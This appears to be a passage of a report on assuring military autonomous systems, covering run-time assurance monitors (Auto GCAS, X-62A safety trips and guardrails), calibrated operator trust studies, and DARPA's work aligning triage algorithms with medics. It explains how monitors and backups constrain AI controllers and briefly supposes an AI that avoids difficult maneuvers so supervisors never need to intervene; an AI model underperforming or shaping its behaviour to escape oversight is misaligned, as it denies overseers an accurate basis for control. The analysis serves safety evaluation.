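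Certification is further behind. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) judged that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might qualify for critical aviation uses, but that complex vision networks could not yet meet the strictest requirements. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan, as part of a project with the European aviation regulator to work out what the rules should be.

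### Specification and intent

A proof shows that a system meets its specification, but the specification may not match what people wanted. An aircraft that stays within 1.5 meters of the centerline can still hit a parked truck, and Asaadi and colleagues expressly excluded obstacles from their claim. An aircraft that never moves would also meet a requirement to stay on the runway. The Patriot system that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 is a more serious example. Its automatic mode fired as designed, so proving that it met its design would not have prevented the loss.

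*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) identifies two ways a system trained by reward can depart from what its designer intended. The reward may not match the designer's aim, or the system may learn something other than what the designer assumes. For example, a robot that seems to have learned to reach a goal square may only have learned to reach a green square.

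Defenders of formal methods can reply that testing has the same weakness, because a tester also needs a definition of failure. A proof at least requires a written definition, which others can criticize. The definition is fairly easy to write for many physical dangers, since nearly everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide.

Verification can also expose unintended behavior. When Cofer's colleagues analyzed a Boeing collision-avoidance network, they confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Testing might never have produced that exact encounter, but engineers can correct such a fault before flight once verification finds it.

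This reply is convincing for narrow physical hazards but much weaker for a requirement such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody has managed to specify. The reply also leaves out the people who supervise the system. Asaadi and colleagues designed a display of their confidence measure for the safety observers who monitor the taxiing aircraft. Only a trial with real observers could show whether they would notice a drop in confidence and stop the aircraft before it left the runway.

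## Automatic safety backups and the pilot's power to override

The safety observers on the taxiing aircraft, like the drone's operator, would have to react in time. Engineers can rely less on people's reactions by deciding in advance who or what takes over from whom, and when. On some fighter jets, software takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, both software and a pilot could take over from an AI.

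### Run-time assurance

The monitors on the taxiing aircraft were one use of a general design called run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- a primary controller, which does the work and may be a person, a neural network or anything else that engineers cannot fully verify
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary
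- a backup controller, which takes over if it is, often with one simple maneuver

Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the primary controller. They can then change the primary controller without repeating the verification. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

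The monitor has to act before the system reaches the boundary. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no brakes can save it. Suppose the patrol drone flies at 8 meters per second and can brake at 10 meters per second squared. It needs 8² ÷ (2 × 10) = 3.2 meters to stop. If its position estimate can be wrong by 5 meters, the rule becomes

*brake when the distance to the hospital boundary ≤ 3.2 + 5 = 8.2 meters*

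In the watch test, the boundary was 80 meters, or 10 seconds of flight, from the wrong turn. The monitor would let the drone fly on for about nine seconds and still stop it before the boundary, whereas the operator's drone stopped after 13 seconds. The monitor only has to detect that the boundary is close, not that the turn was wrong.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

In the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the primary controller. The system uses no machine learning. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example after passing out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Such crashes accounted for a quarter of the Air Force fighters destroyed over 40 years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin,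 Turner and colleagues, 2012).

The Air Force tried warnings first. A warning must sound early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when an alert pilot sees no danger. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) explained that pilots soon ignored the warnings or switched the systems off. Warnings also cannot help an unconscious pilot.

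Engineers built an early automatic version in the mid-1980s, but its radar could detect only the ground directly below the jet. From 1992 the system used a digital map of the terrain, which let it check the ground ahead. It entered service on F-16s in 2014 and works as follows:

1. Software predicts the path the jet would take if it began a recovery now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
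2. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the jet and builds a profile from the highest points.
3. If the predicted recovery path would touch that profile, plus a safety buffer, the software flies the recovery.
4. It returns control as soon as the jet is on course to clear the ground.

A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a recovery would still clear it.

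### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

Auto GCAS has three top-level requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive if saving the jet might violate either of the first two. For example, it does not act during aerial refueling or landing, or when a part it depends on has failed. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system must stay inactive after such a failure because faulty orientation data could cause the software to pull an aircraft into the ground.

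This order makes sense because pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, and it saves nobody when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore needed to define precisely what counted as a nuisance.

Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but a jet in a steep dive needs far more height to recover than one in a gentle descent. The new measure was "time available", the number of seconds left before even a maximum-effort recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing of their recovery and their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

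The study produced a threshold of 1.5 seconds of available time. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time left does not count as a nuisance. Researchers still use this general idea. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive".

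The threshold also helps explain why warnings failed. A pilot who takes two seconds to react needs a warning with more than two seconds left, when an alert pilot would still consider it premature. Software reacts fast enough that it doesn't have to act until the last 1.5 seconds.

### The pilot's override

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off. A second setting shrinks the safety buffers for low flying, which reduces protection. A disoriented pilot who feels sure that the jet is climbing could cancel a recovery that would have saved it. But Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more, and pilots who trust it are more likely to leave it on.

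Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. They also saw a danger that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more recklessly because they expect it to save them, though interviews cannot measure how often that happens.

Auto GCAS can recover an aircraft when a human supervisor cannot, as it did over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, ordered the student three times to recover, but could act only through the unconscious student. Auto GCAS recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

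Patriot's automatic mode and Auto GCAS both act unless a person stops them, so they would be close together on a scale of autonomy levels, but their mistakes have very different consequences. An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS interrupts the pilot for a few seconds, while a Patriot interceptor launched in error can kill a friendly crew. Auto GCAS's task is also easier, because terrain doesn't move and the software has a map of it.

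### Counting the aircraft saved

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, so they may differ only because one is older.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of F-22s, and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one disputed case, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the jet without further help. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water. Lockheed Martin relied on a different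 Pentagon safety office, which confirmed only the Alaska case.

The F-22's boundary makes such disputes more likely. The F-16's boundary follows the terrain, but the F-22's is a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. An F-22 that drops below that altitude may still have plenty of room to recover, so it is harder to show that the jet would have crashed.

AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. A full evaluation would compare the saves with the false recoveries and the crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force could probably compile much of this data, because the system is required to record every activation.

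### An AI at the controls of the X-62A

ACE replaced the pilot in this arrangement with an AI. Its test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School. According to AFRL, AI agents first flew it in December 2022, in 12 flight tests that ACE shared with an Air Force program. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. ACE also measured whether pilots trusted the AI.

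In September 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. They began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a total of 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

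Besides the safety pilots, the X-62A has "safety trips" as a backup. They date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team had left this system unchanged while giving the jet to "completely unproven robots".

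| Arrangement | Who flies | Who takes over | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Software | A recovery is about to become impossible |
| X-62A safety trips | AI | Software, then the safety pilot | The jet nears one of more than 200 limits |
| X-62A safety pilot | AI | Safety pilot | The pilot decides that it is necessary |

The flights are good evidence that run-time assurance lets engineers test an unproven controller on a real fighter. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, sometimes within a day. It could work that fast partly because the safety trips did not depend on how the AI worked.

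The 21 flights are much weaker evidence that the AI itself is safe. Even if all of them had been dogfights with the same software and no disengagements, the true rate of flights needing a disengagement could still be as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the software kept changing, and only some of the flights were dogfights. The Air Force's statement covers only the pilots' switch, so it doesn't show how often the automatic trips disconnected the AI.

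The flights also do not show that a safety pilot could have stepped in at the worst moment. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot would have had to act well before then, by guessing what the AI would do next.

Officials withheld the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won missed much of what the tests had accomplished. An AI can indeed lose a dogfight and still fly safely. But an AI that avoided every difficult maneuver would also have given the safety pilot no reason to intervene. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell how hard the AI was fighting when it stayed within the limits, so they cannot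 judge whether it was both safe and effective.

### Pilots who tried to break the limits

A year later, engineers tested a backup on the same aircraft by asking a pilot to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup maneuver, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

*command sent to the jet = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

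The weight λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region where the backup can still keep it safe. The pilot feels the software take over gradually and regains full control by steering away from the limit.

Over five flights in September 2024, pilots tried to push the X-62A past limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the software had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then descend below it. The software passed all 14 test points. Fourteen is a small number, but each deliberate attempt to break a limit provides more evidence than an ordinary flight that never comes near one. The same applies to the red team's attacks on the Little Bird helicopter.

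When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet took a moment to respond to the software's command. Singletary and colleagues counted this as a success, but a tester who allowed no overshoot would have failed the software. The software's model of the jet also left out wind.

The Air Force Test Center reports using the X-62A to test rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. Israel's Ministry of Defense has signed a contract to equip its F-16s with a system that takes over when a crash is imminent, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, published December 2, 2026.

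### Boundaries that nobody can write down

All these systems can be tested because someone has written the boundary as a calculation. For an altitude floor, the calculation is

*margin = current altitude − minimum altitude*

and the jet is within the limit as long as the margin is zero or more. Testers can measure the margin, choose a pass mark, send a pilot to attack the limit and let anyone check the result. They can also test whether the backup takes over early enough, because physics determines how much room a recovery needs.

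Nobody has a comparable calculation for "this target is lawful" or "the commander would still approve of this attack". One solution is to use a physical boundary as a proxy, as the Pentagon's directive does when it requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a set time and area. Software can enforce both limits exactly, but they would not have protected the hospital ship in the earlier example, which sailed into the permitted area at a permitted time. More generally, *Certified Control* argues that a monitor is a sound basis for safety only if its check is sufficient to ensure safety.

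Developers could instead train a neural network to recognize forbidden targets and use it as the monitor. That would put a learned component in the part of the system that was supposed to be simple enough to verify, and the monitor might miss the same disguised or unusual targets that the weapon misses.

The backup also needs a safe action to take. A fighter can nearly always climb away from the ground, and a drone can usually hover. A Patriot crew facing a possible missile has no equivalent action, because holding fire is safe only if there is no missile.

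When software has no boundary to check or no safe action to take, a person must decide whether to override, and testers again need something like the watch test. For example, the X-62A's safety trips could catch dangerous flying, but they had no limit that would catch a jet flying safely toward the wrong target.

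## Calibrated trust between operators and autonomous systems

Researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. A pilot who trusts a jet's software too much will not check it, and so will not stop the jet from flying toward the wrong target, while a pilot who trusts it too little will spend the flight watching an autopilot that needs no help. Asking people how much they trust a machine is not enough to measure calibrated trust.

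### Attitude, behavior and calibration

Researchers still use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust in people and machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

Reliance is a behavior, such as switching a system on, accepting its advice or leaving it alone to work. Trust is an attitude that makes reliance more likely, but an operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to engage it, or distrust it and use it anyway because they have too much else to do. Some researchers define trust as a willingness to take a risk, and DARPA later defined it similarly, as willingness to delegate. Lee and See kept the attitude separate from willingness and behavior because workload and self-confidence also affect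 what people do.

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's capabilities. Confidence of 90 percent is sensible for one system and reckless for another, so nobody can judge calibration from the operator alone. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

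Operators can rely on a system they don't trust, and their distrust can be poorly calibrated. Suppose a patrol drone's operator considers its software unreliable but accepts all its recommendations because watching four screens leaves no time to check them. The software is in fact nearly always right. A questionnaire would record low trust and the drone's log would record complete reliance, but neither would show that the operator had misjudged the software.

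An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in each situation. For example, software might be right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 50 percent in fog. An operator whose confidence drops only from 75 to 70 percent in fog has what Lee and See call poor resolution. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust applies to a particular part or function of a system. Experienced fighter pilots seem capable of specific trust. In an Air Force study that PsyPost describes, they could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so one bad drone did not have to ruin their trust in the whole group.

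### Scoring 100 recommendations

Suppose new software recommends changes to a drone's route, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right. In the first month, the operator checks them carefully.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 5 |
| Rejected | 8 | 15 |

The operator relies on the software appropriately by accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, so

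*appropriate reliance = (right ones accepted + wrong ones rejected) ÷ all recommendations*

which here is (72 + 15) ÷ 100, or 87 percent.

After a few good weeks, the operator trusts the software more and checks it less. The next table compares the operator before and after this change with two people who never check it.

| Operator | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Appropriate reliance |
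|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, in the first month | 72 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 87% |
| The same operator, more trusting | 78 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 83% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts 80 percent at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |

Greater trust led the operator to accept six more correct recommendations but also ten more incorrect ones, so appropriate reliance fell by four points. More trust improves appropriate reliance only when it increases correct acceptances more than incorrect ones.

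The person in the last row knows exactly how reliable the software is and accepts its recommendations at that rate. Their trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but they make worse decisions than if they accepted every recommendation, because they cannot tell which ones are bad.

An operator who never checks the software, like the Patriot crew that approves every engagement, can still score well on appropriate reliance if the software is usually right. The measure also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, although flying over a hospital may be far worse than ignoring a good shortcut. If a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the operator's growing trust raises the total harm from 58 units to 152. Testers should therefore report all four cells as well as the percentage.

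### Army experiments on transparency

Explanations are one way to help operators tell good advice from bad, and Army researchers were testing them on operators before DARPA chose the teams for its Explainable AI program. Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed a model of "agent transparency" in 2014. An agent here is software that pursues a goal with some independence. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels of information:

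- what the agent is doing, including its goals and plans
- why it is doing it, including the constraints it is working under
- what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the middle level on 60 people. Each participant guided a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone through a city while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. The messages from headquarters contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones.

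One group of 20 learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third group saw the reason and how long ago someone had reported it, such as an hour.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 12 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 6 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
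| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

(The published totals in the third row differ slightly from the sums of the first two.)

Participants who saw no reasons for the recommendations caught fewer than half of the wrong ones. Eight participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight were in this group. Giving reasons helped considerably, but adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous, since it is hard to know whether fog reported an hour ago still matters.

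The group shown the reason alone made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least. A manager choosing a display by its trust ratings would have picked the one with the age of the report. Giving a reason significantly reduced wrong acceptances compared with giving none (p = 0.001), but the improvement in total score narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 20 people in each group, the four-point difference in trust between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

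Giving participants reasons did not increase the workload they reported. However, they took about eight seconds on average to decide, and the simulation paused during that time, but a real convoy would have kept moving.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then made little difference overall, probably because people could compare the routes for themselves. With reasons, people who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than those who had said they were more prone to it. A finding about transparency from one display and one group of operators may therefore not hold for other displays or operators.

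### Managing several vehicles with IMPACT

The Pentagon also funded a project called IMPACT, in which an agent planned missions for a team of air, ground and sea vehicles. In the laboratory version, the agent proposed and ranked two plans for defending a base, and college students chose between them.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues gave every participant eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed the basic plan, the middle one added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for something, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. A participant who always took the first choice would have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

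Students made better decisions as transparency increased. At the highest level of transparency, they were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not. This result is more encouraging than RoboLeader's because trust and decision quality improved together.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reported similar gains in performance and calibration from a follow-up experiment, again with no significant rise in perceived workload. But participants took longer to respond when they had more to read. That delay is probably acceptable when an operator is planning a patrol, but not when the operator is trying to stop a wrong turn.

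Researchers disagree more about whether displays should show uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty, and *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* warns that showing uncertainty may lower trust. In an Army study of a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers, people trusted the robot most when its display showed its plans, reasoning and predictions. Adding uncertainty lowered trust slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

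A small fall in trust may be appropriate here, as it is when a good explanation shows people that a system is unreliable. The mule study could not determine whether the fall was appropriate because it measured only people's understanding of the robot and their trust in it. Participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's decisions.

### Whether trust ratings predict behavior

All these studies measured trust with questionnaires. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether such ratings predict what military aviators do. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four tasks at once in a simulator: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, and the simulator sometimes prompted them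 to do so.

The aviators rated their general tendency to trust technology before the experiment and their trust in this automation after each of four five-minute trials. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on. Its reliability, which was 90 percent in some trials and 70 percent in others, did not affect their use of it either.

The task mattered much more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. These results support Lee and See's decision to treat trust as one of several influences on reliance.

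With only 17 aviators, the study cannot rule out a modest link between trust and use, and five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference between 70 and 90 percent reliability. How long they kept the automation switched on also does not show whether they were right to use it, although their scores rose by about one point for every 10 percent increase in use.

Hartzler, a scientist at the defense company CAE USA, worked on an experiment with contrasting results, in which people reported their trust during the task. Behavior that suggests high trust was more common when they reported high trust. The timing of the reports may explain the difference, since a rating given after a trial combines moments when the person trusted the machine with moments when they did not.

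### Trust in a dogfight

DARPA's ACE program needed a way to measure pilots' trust in the AI during flight. Pilots would be commanding a wider battle while the AI flew, so they would be too busy to watch it constantly or fill in a questionnaire. The contractor SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with the University of Iowa, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the team modeled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with the AI's actual ability.

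*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a SoarTech presentation, set out how that comparison might work. It borrowed a rule that compares the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance of success, the AI's actual chance, and the pilot's own chance of success by hand.

*overtrust: believed AI chance > pilot's own chance > real AI chance*

*undertrust: believed AI chance < pilot's own chance < real AI chance*

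If a pilot would win 60 percent of fights by hand and thinks the AI would win 70 percent, but it would really win only 50, the pilot overtrusts it under the rule, because flying by hand is the better choice. If the same pilot thinks the AI would win 90 percent and it would really win 65, this is not overtrust under the rule, because letting the AI fly is still the better choice. Lee and See's definition would count this second case as overtrust. The rule is useful in the cockpit because it covers only the mistakes that lead to the wrong choice between pilot and AI, but a pilot who overestimates the AI this much may be slow to take over when its chances drop.

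The team built a virtual-reality helmet display that showed whether the jet was on the offensive or the defensive and gave an estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the offensive/defensive indicator useful. The estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would help only if it was reliable. The AI also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

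### Results from live flights

Air Force test pilots flew many of the trust experiments in the University of Iowa's L-29s, two-seat jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record the pilot's physical responses. DARPA said the measurements gave researchers "clues as to whether the pilot is trusting the AI or not". In January 2023 the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators, and DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A.

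Few results from this flying are public. The main one comes from *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). In an experiment with nine combat scenarios in live flight, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers identified three possible signs of trust: whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. The researchers used conventional trust ratings to validate these signs.

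This was an advance, because earlier studies had mostly asked people about their trust afterward and had not put them in a live dogfight. But Highland and colleagues did not yet measure calibration, and left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

Each sign is ambiguous until someone makes that comparison. A pilot who disengages the AI may trust it too little or may have just prevented a collision. A pilot who rarely looks at what the AI is doing may trust it or may be absorbed in the other task. Workload also depends on the fight, and *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) investigates how much it varies with factors such as the distance between the jets. Ranes and colleagues excluded physiological measures from their analysis of trust because they consider them closer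 to a measure of stress.

The sample of nine pilots is also very small. Even if all nine had caught a planted error, up to 28 percent of similar pilots might still miss it, at the 95 percent confidence level.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later study partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing their other work. Pilots flew live combat maneuvers with and without the system while the researchers recorded their gaze, mental workload and performance. With the system on, performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. The autonomy was simulated, however, so the pilots were not responding to the errors of a real AI.

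### Whether a program that wants more trust can measure calibration

DARPA says its ACE program "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy". A critic could object that a program with this goal cannot measure calibration neutrally. If rising trust counts as success, managers and contractors have a reason to choose measures that show trust rising and little reason to look for pilots who trust the AI too much.

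DARPA's 2019 announcement, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, listed measuring and calibrating trust as aims alongside increasing it. Among the contractors, SoarTech said that pilots should take control when the autonomy does something it shouldn't, and Taylor told an industry conference that calibration must sometimes mean telling the user "to trust the system less".

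Raising pilots' trust in an AI improves its calibration when they trust the AI less than its reliability warrants. Some pilots may have undertrusted AI in this way in 2020, when an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator contest that DARPA ran. Raising trust conflicts with calibrating it when the AI is about to make a mistake, which is the case that matters most for human control.

The reply shows that ACE's researchers understood the problem, but the published results do not show that they solved it. Smith and Schnell's pilots may have had good reason to trust the autonomy more, since they also performed better. To tell whether the added trust was justified, testers would need to know whether the pilots caught more of the autonomy's errors.

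Whatever its stated goal, a program could measure calibration fairly by deciding in advance which flights will include bad flying by the AI and reporting trust separately for those flights. Suppose pilots' trust ratings rise from 60 to 80 when the AI flies well and from 40 to 70 when it flies badly. Average trust has risen by 25 points, but the gap between good and bad flights has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so the pilots' trust has become a poorer guide to when they should take over.

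## Alignment with a human decision-maker and willingness to delegate

To check whether an operator's trust is calibrated, testers need to know when the machine is right. In battlefield medicine, experts often disagree about the right decision, for example when a lone medic has to choose which of two badly wounded people to treat first. DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program looks for a way to evaluate algorithms that make such decisions. Its researchers measure how closely an algorithm's choices match a particular person's, and then whether that person would delegate decisions to it.

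### Triage without an agreed answer

Most tests of AI compare its answers with ones that people already agree on. In its solicitation, DARPA argued that this is impossible in "difficult" domains, where trusted experts disagree, time is short and values conflict. One example is triage, which means sorting casualties by priority when there is not enough care for everyone. For such domains, DARPA proposed to base trust on human attributes instead, such as attitude to risk. A surgeon choosing a deputy might care about how the deputy weighs risks as well as how often the deputy makes mistakes.

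DARPA had two long-term uses in mind. Software for a small unit without an experienced medic would imitate a group of respected experts. Software for a field hospital would imitate the senior surgeon in charge, because that surgeon would probably have to answer for the software's decisions.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (June 2023) named the teams. Raytheon BBN and SoarTech would measure how people decide, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms. CACI would test the work of all four. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses would advise on policy and ethics.

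### Probes and attributes

The researchers begin with probes, short questions about a described emergency. In most probes, the person chooses from a few options, and each choice reveals something about their priorities. DARPA allowed at most hundreds of questions per domain, partly so that troops might one day use them to tune a system before accepting it.

Hu, Ray and colleagues, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), published an early set of 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Each answer was labeled as high or low on an attribute such as fairness or aversion to risk. The program's later evaluation used four attributes:

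| Attribute | What a high scorer does |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Gives less priority to patients who are morally responsible for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Gives more priority to patients from the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when danger appears |
| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for more casualties |

### Steering a language model

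Kitware's software uses a language model to rate the options and a separate formula to choose one. The model receives a definition of an attribute and five similar examples, writes a reason, and then scores every option on that attribute. The formula picks the option whose scores are closest to a target profile, which might be a particular medic's. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and reports tests of it on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers.

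A poster from Kitware (2025) shows how a target profile can change a triage decision. Patient A has the more urgent wound but intentionally harmed other people. The baseline system, which has no target profile, treats Patient A first, while the system steered toward a high focus on moral judgment treats Patient B. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the target for merit focus is 0.8 and the model scores treating A at 0.1 and treating B at 0.9. The formula picks B because its score is 0.1 from the target, while A's is 0.7 away.

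This rule can exaggerate a person's leanings. A medic who favors the home unit in seven cases out of ten has a target of 0.7. If one option scores 1 for affiliation and the other scores 0, the first is always closer to the target, so the software will favor the home unit every time. Developers can reduce this problem by matching the whole spread of a person's choices instead of the average.

### Scoring two decision-makers

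Suppose a medic and two algorithms answer the same ten probes on each attribute. Each score below is the share of answers on the high side of that attribute.

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Personal safety | Search or stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Algorithm A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Algorithm B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

One simple way to compare them is to treat each profile as a point in space and measure the distance between the points:

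*distance from A = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17*

*distance from B = √(0.4² + 0.6² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.75*

With four attributes that run from 0 to 1, the greatest possible distance is 2. Dividing each distance by 2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.91 for A and 0.63 for B. If ITM's theory is correct, the medic should trust A more.

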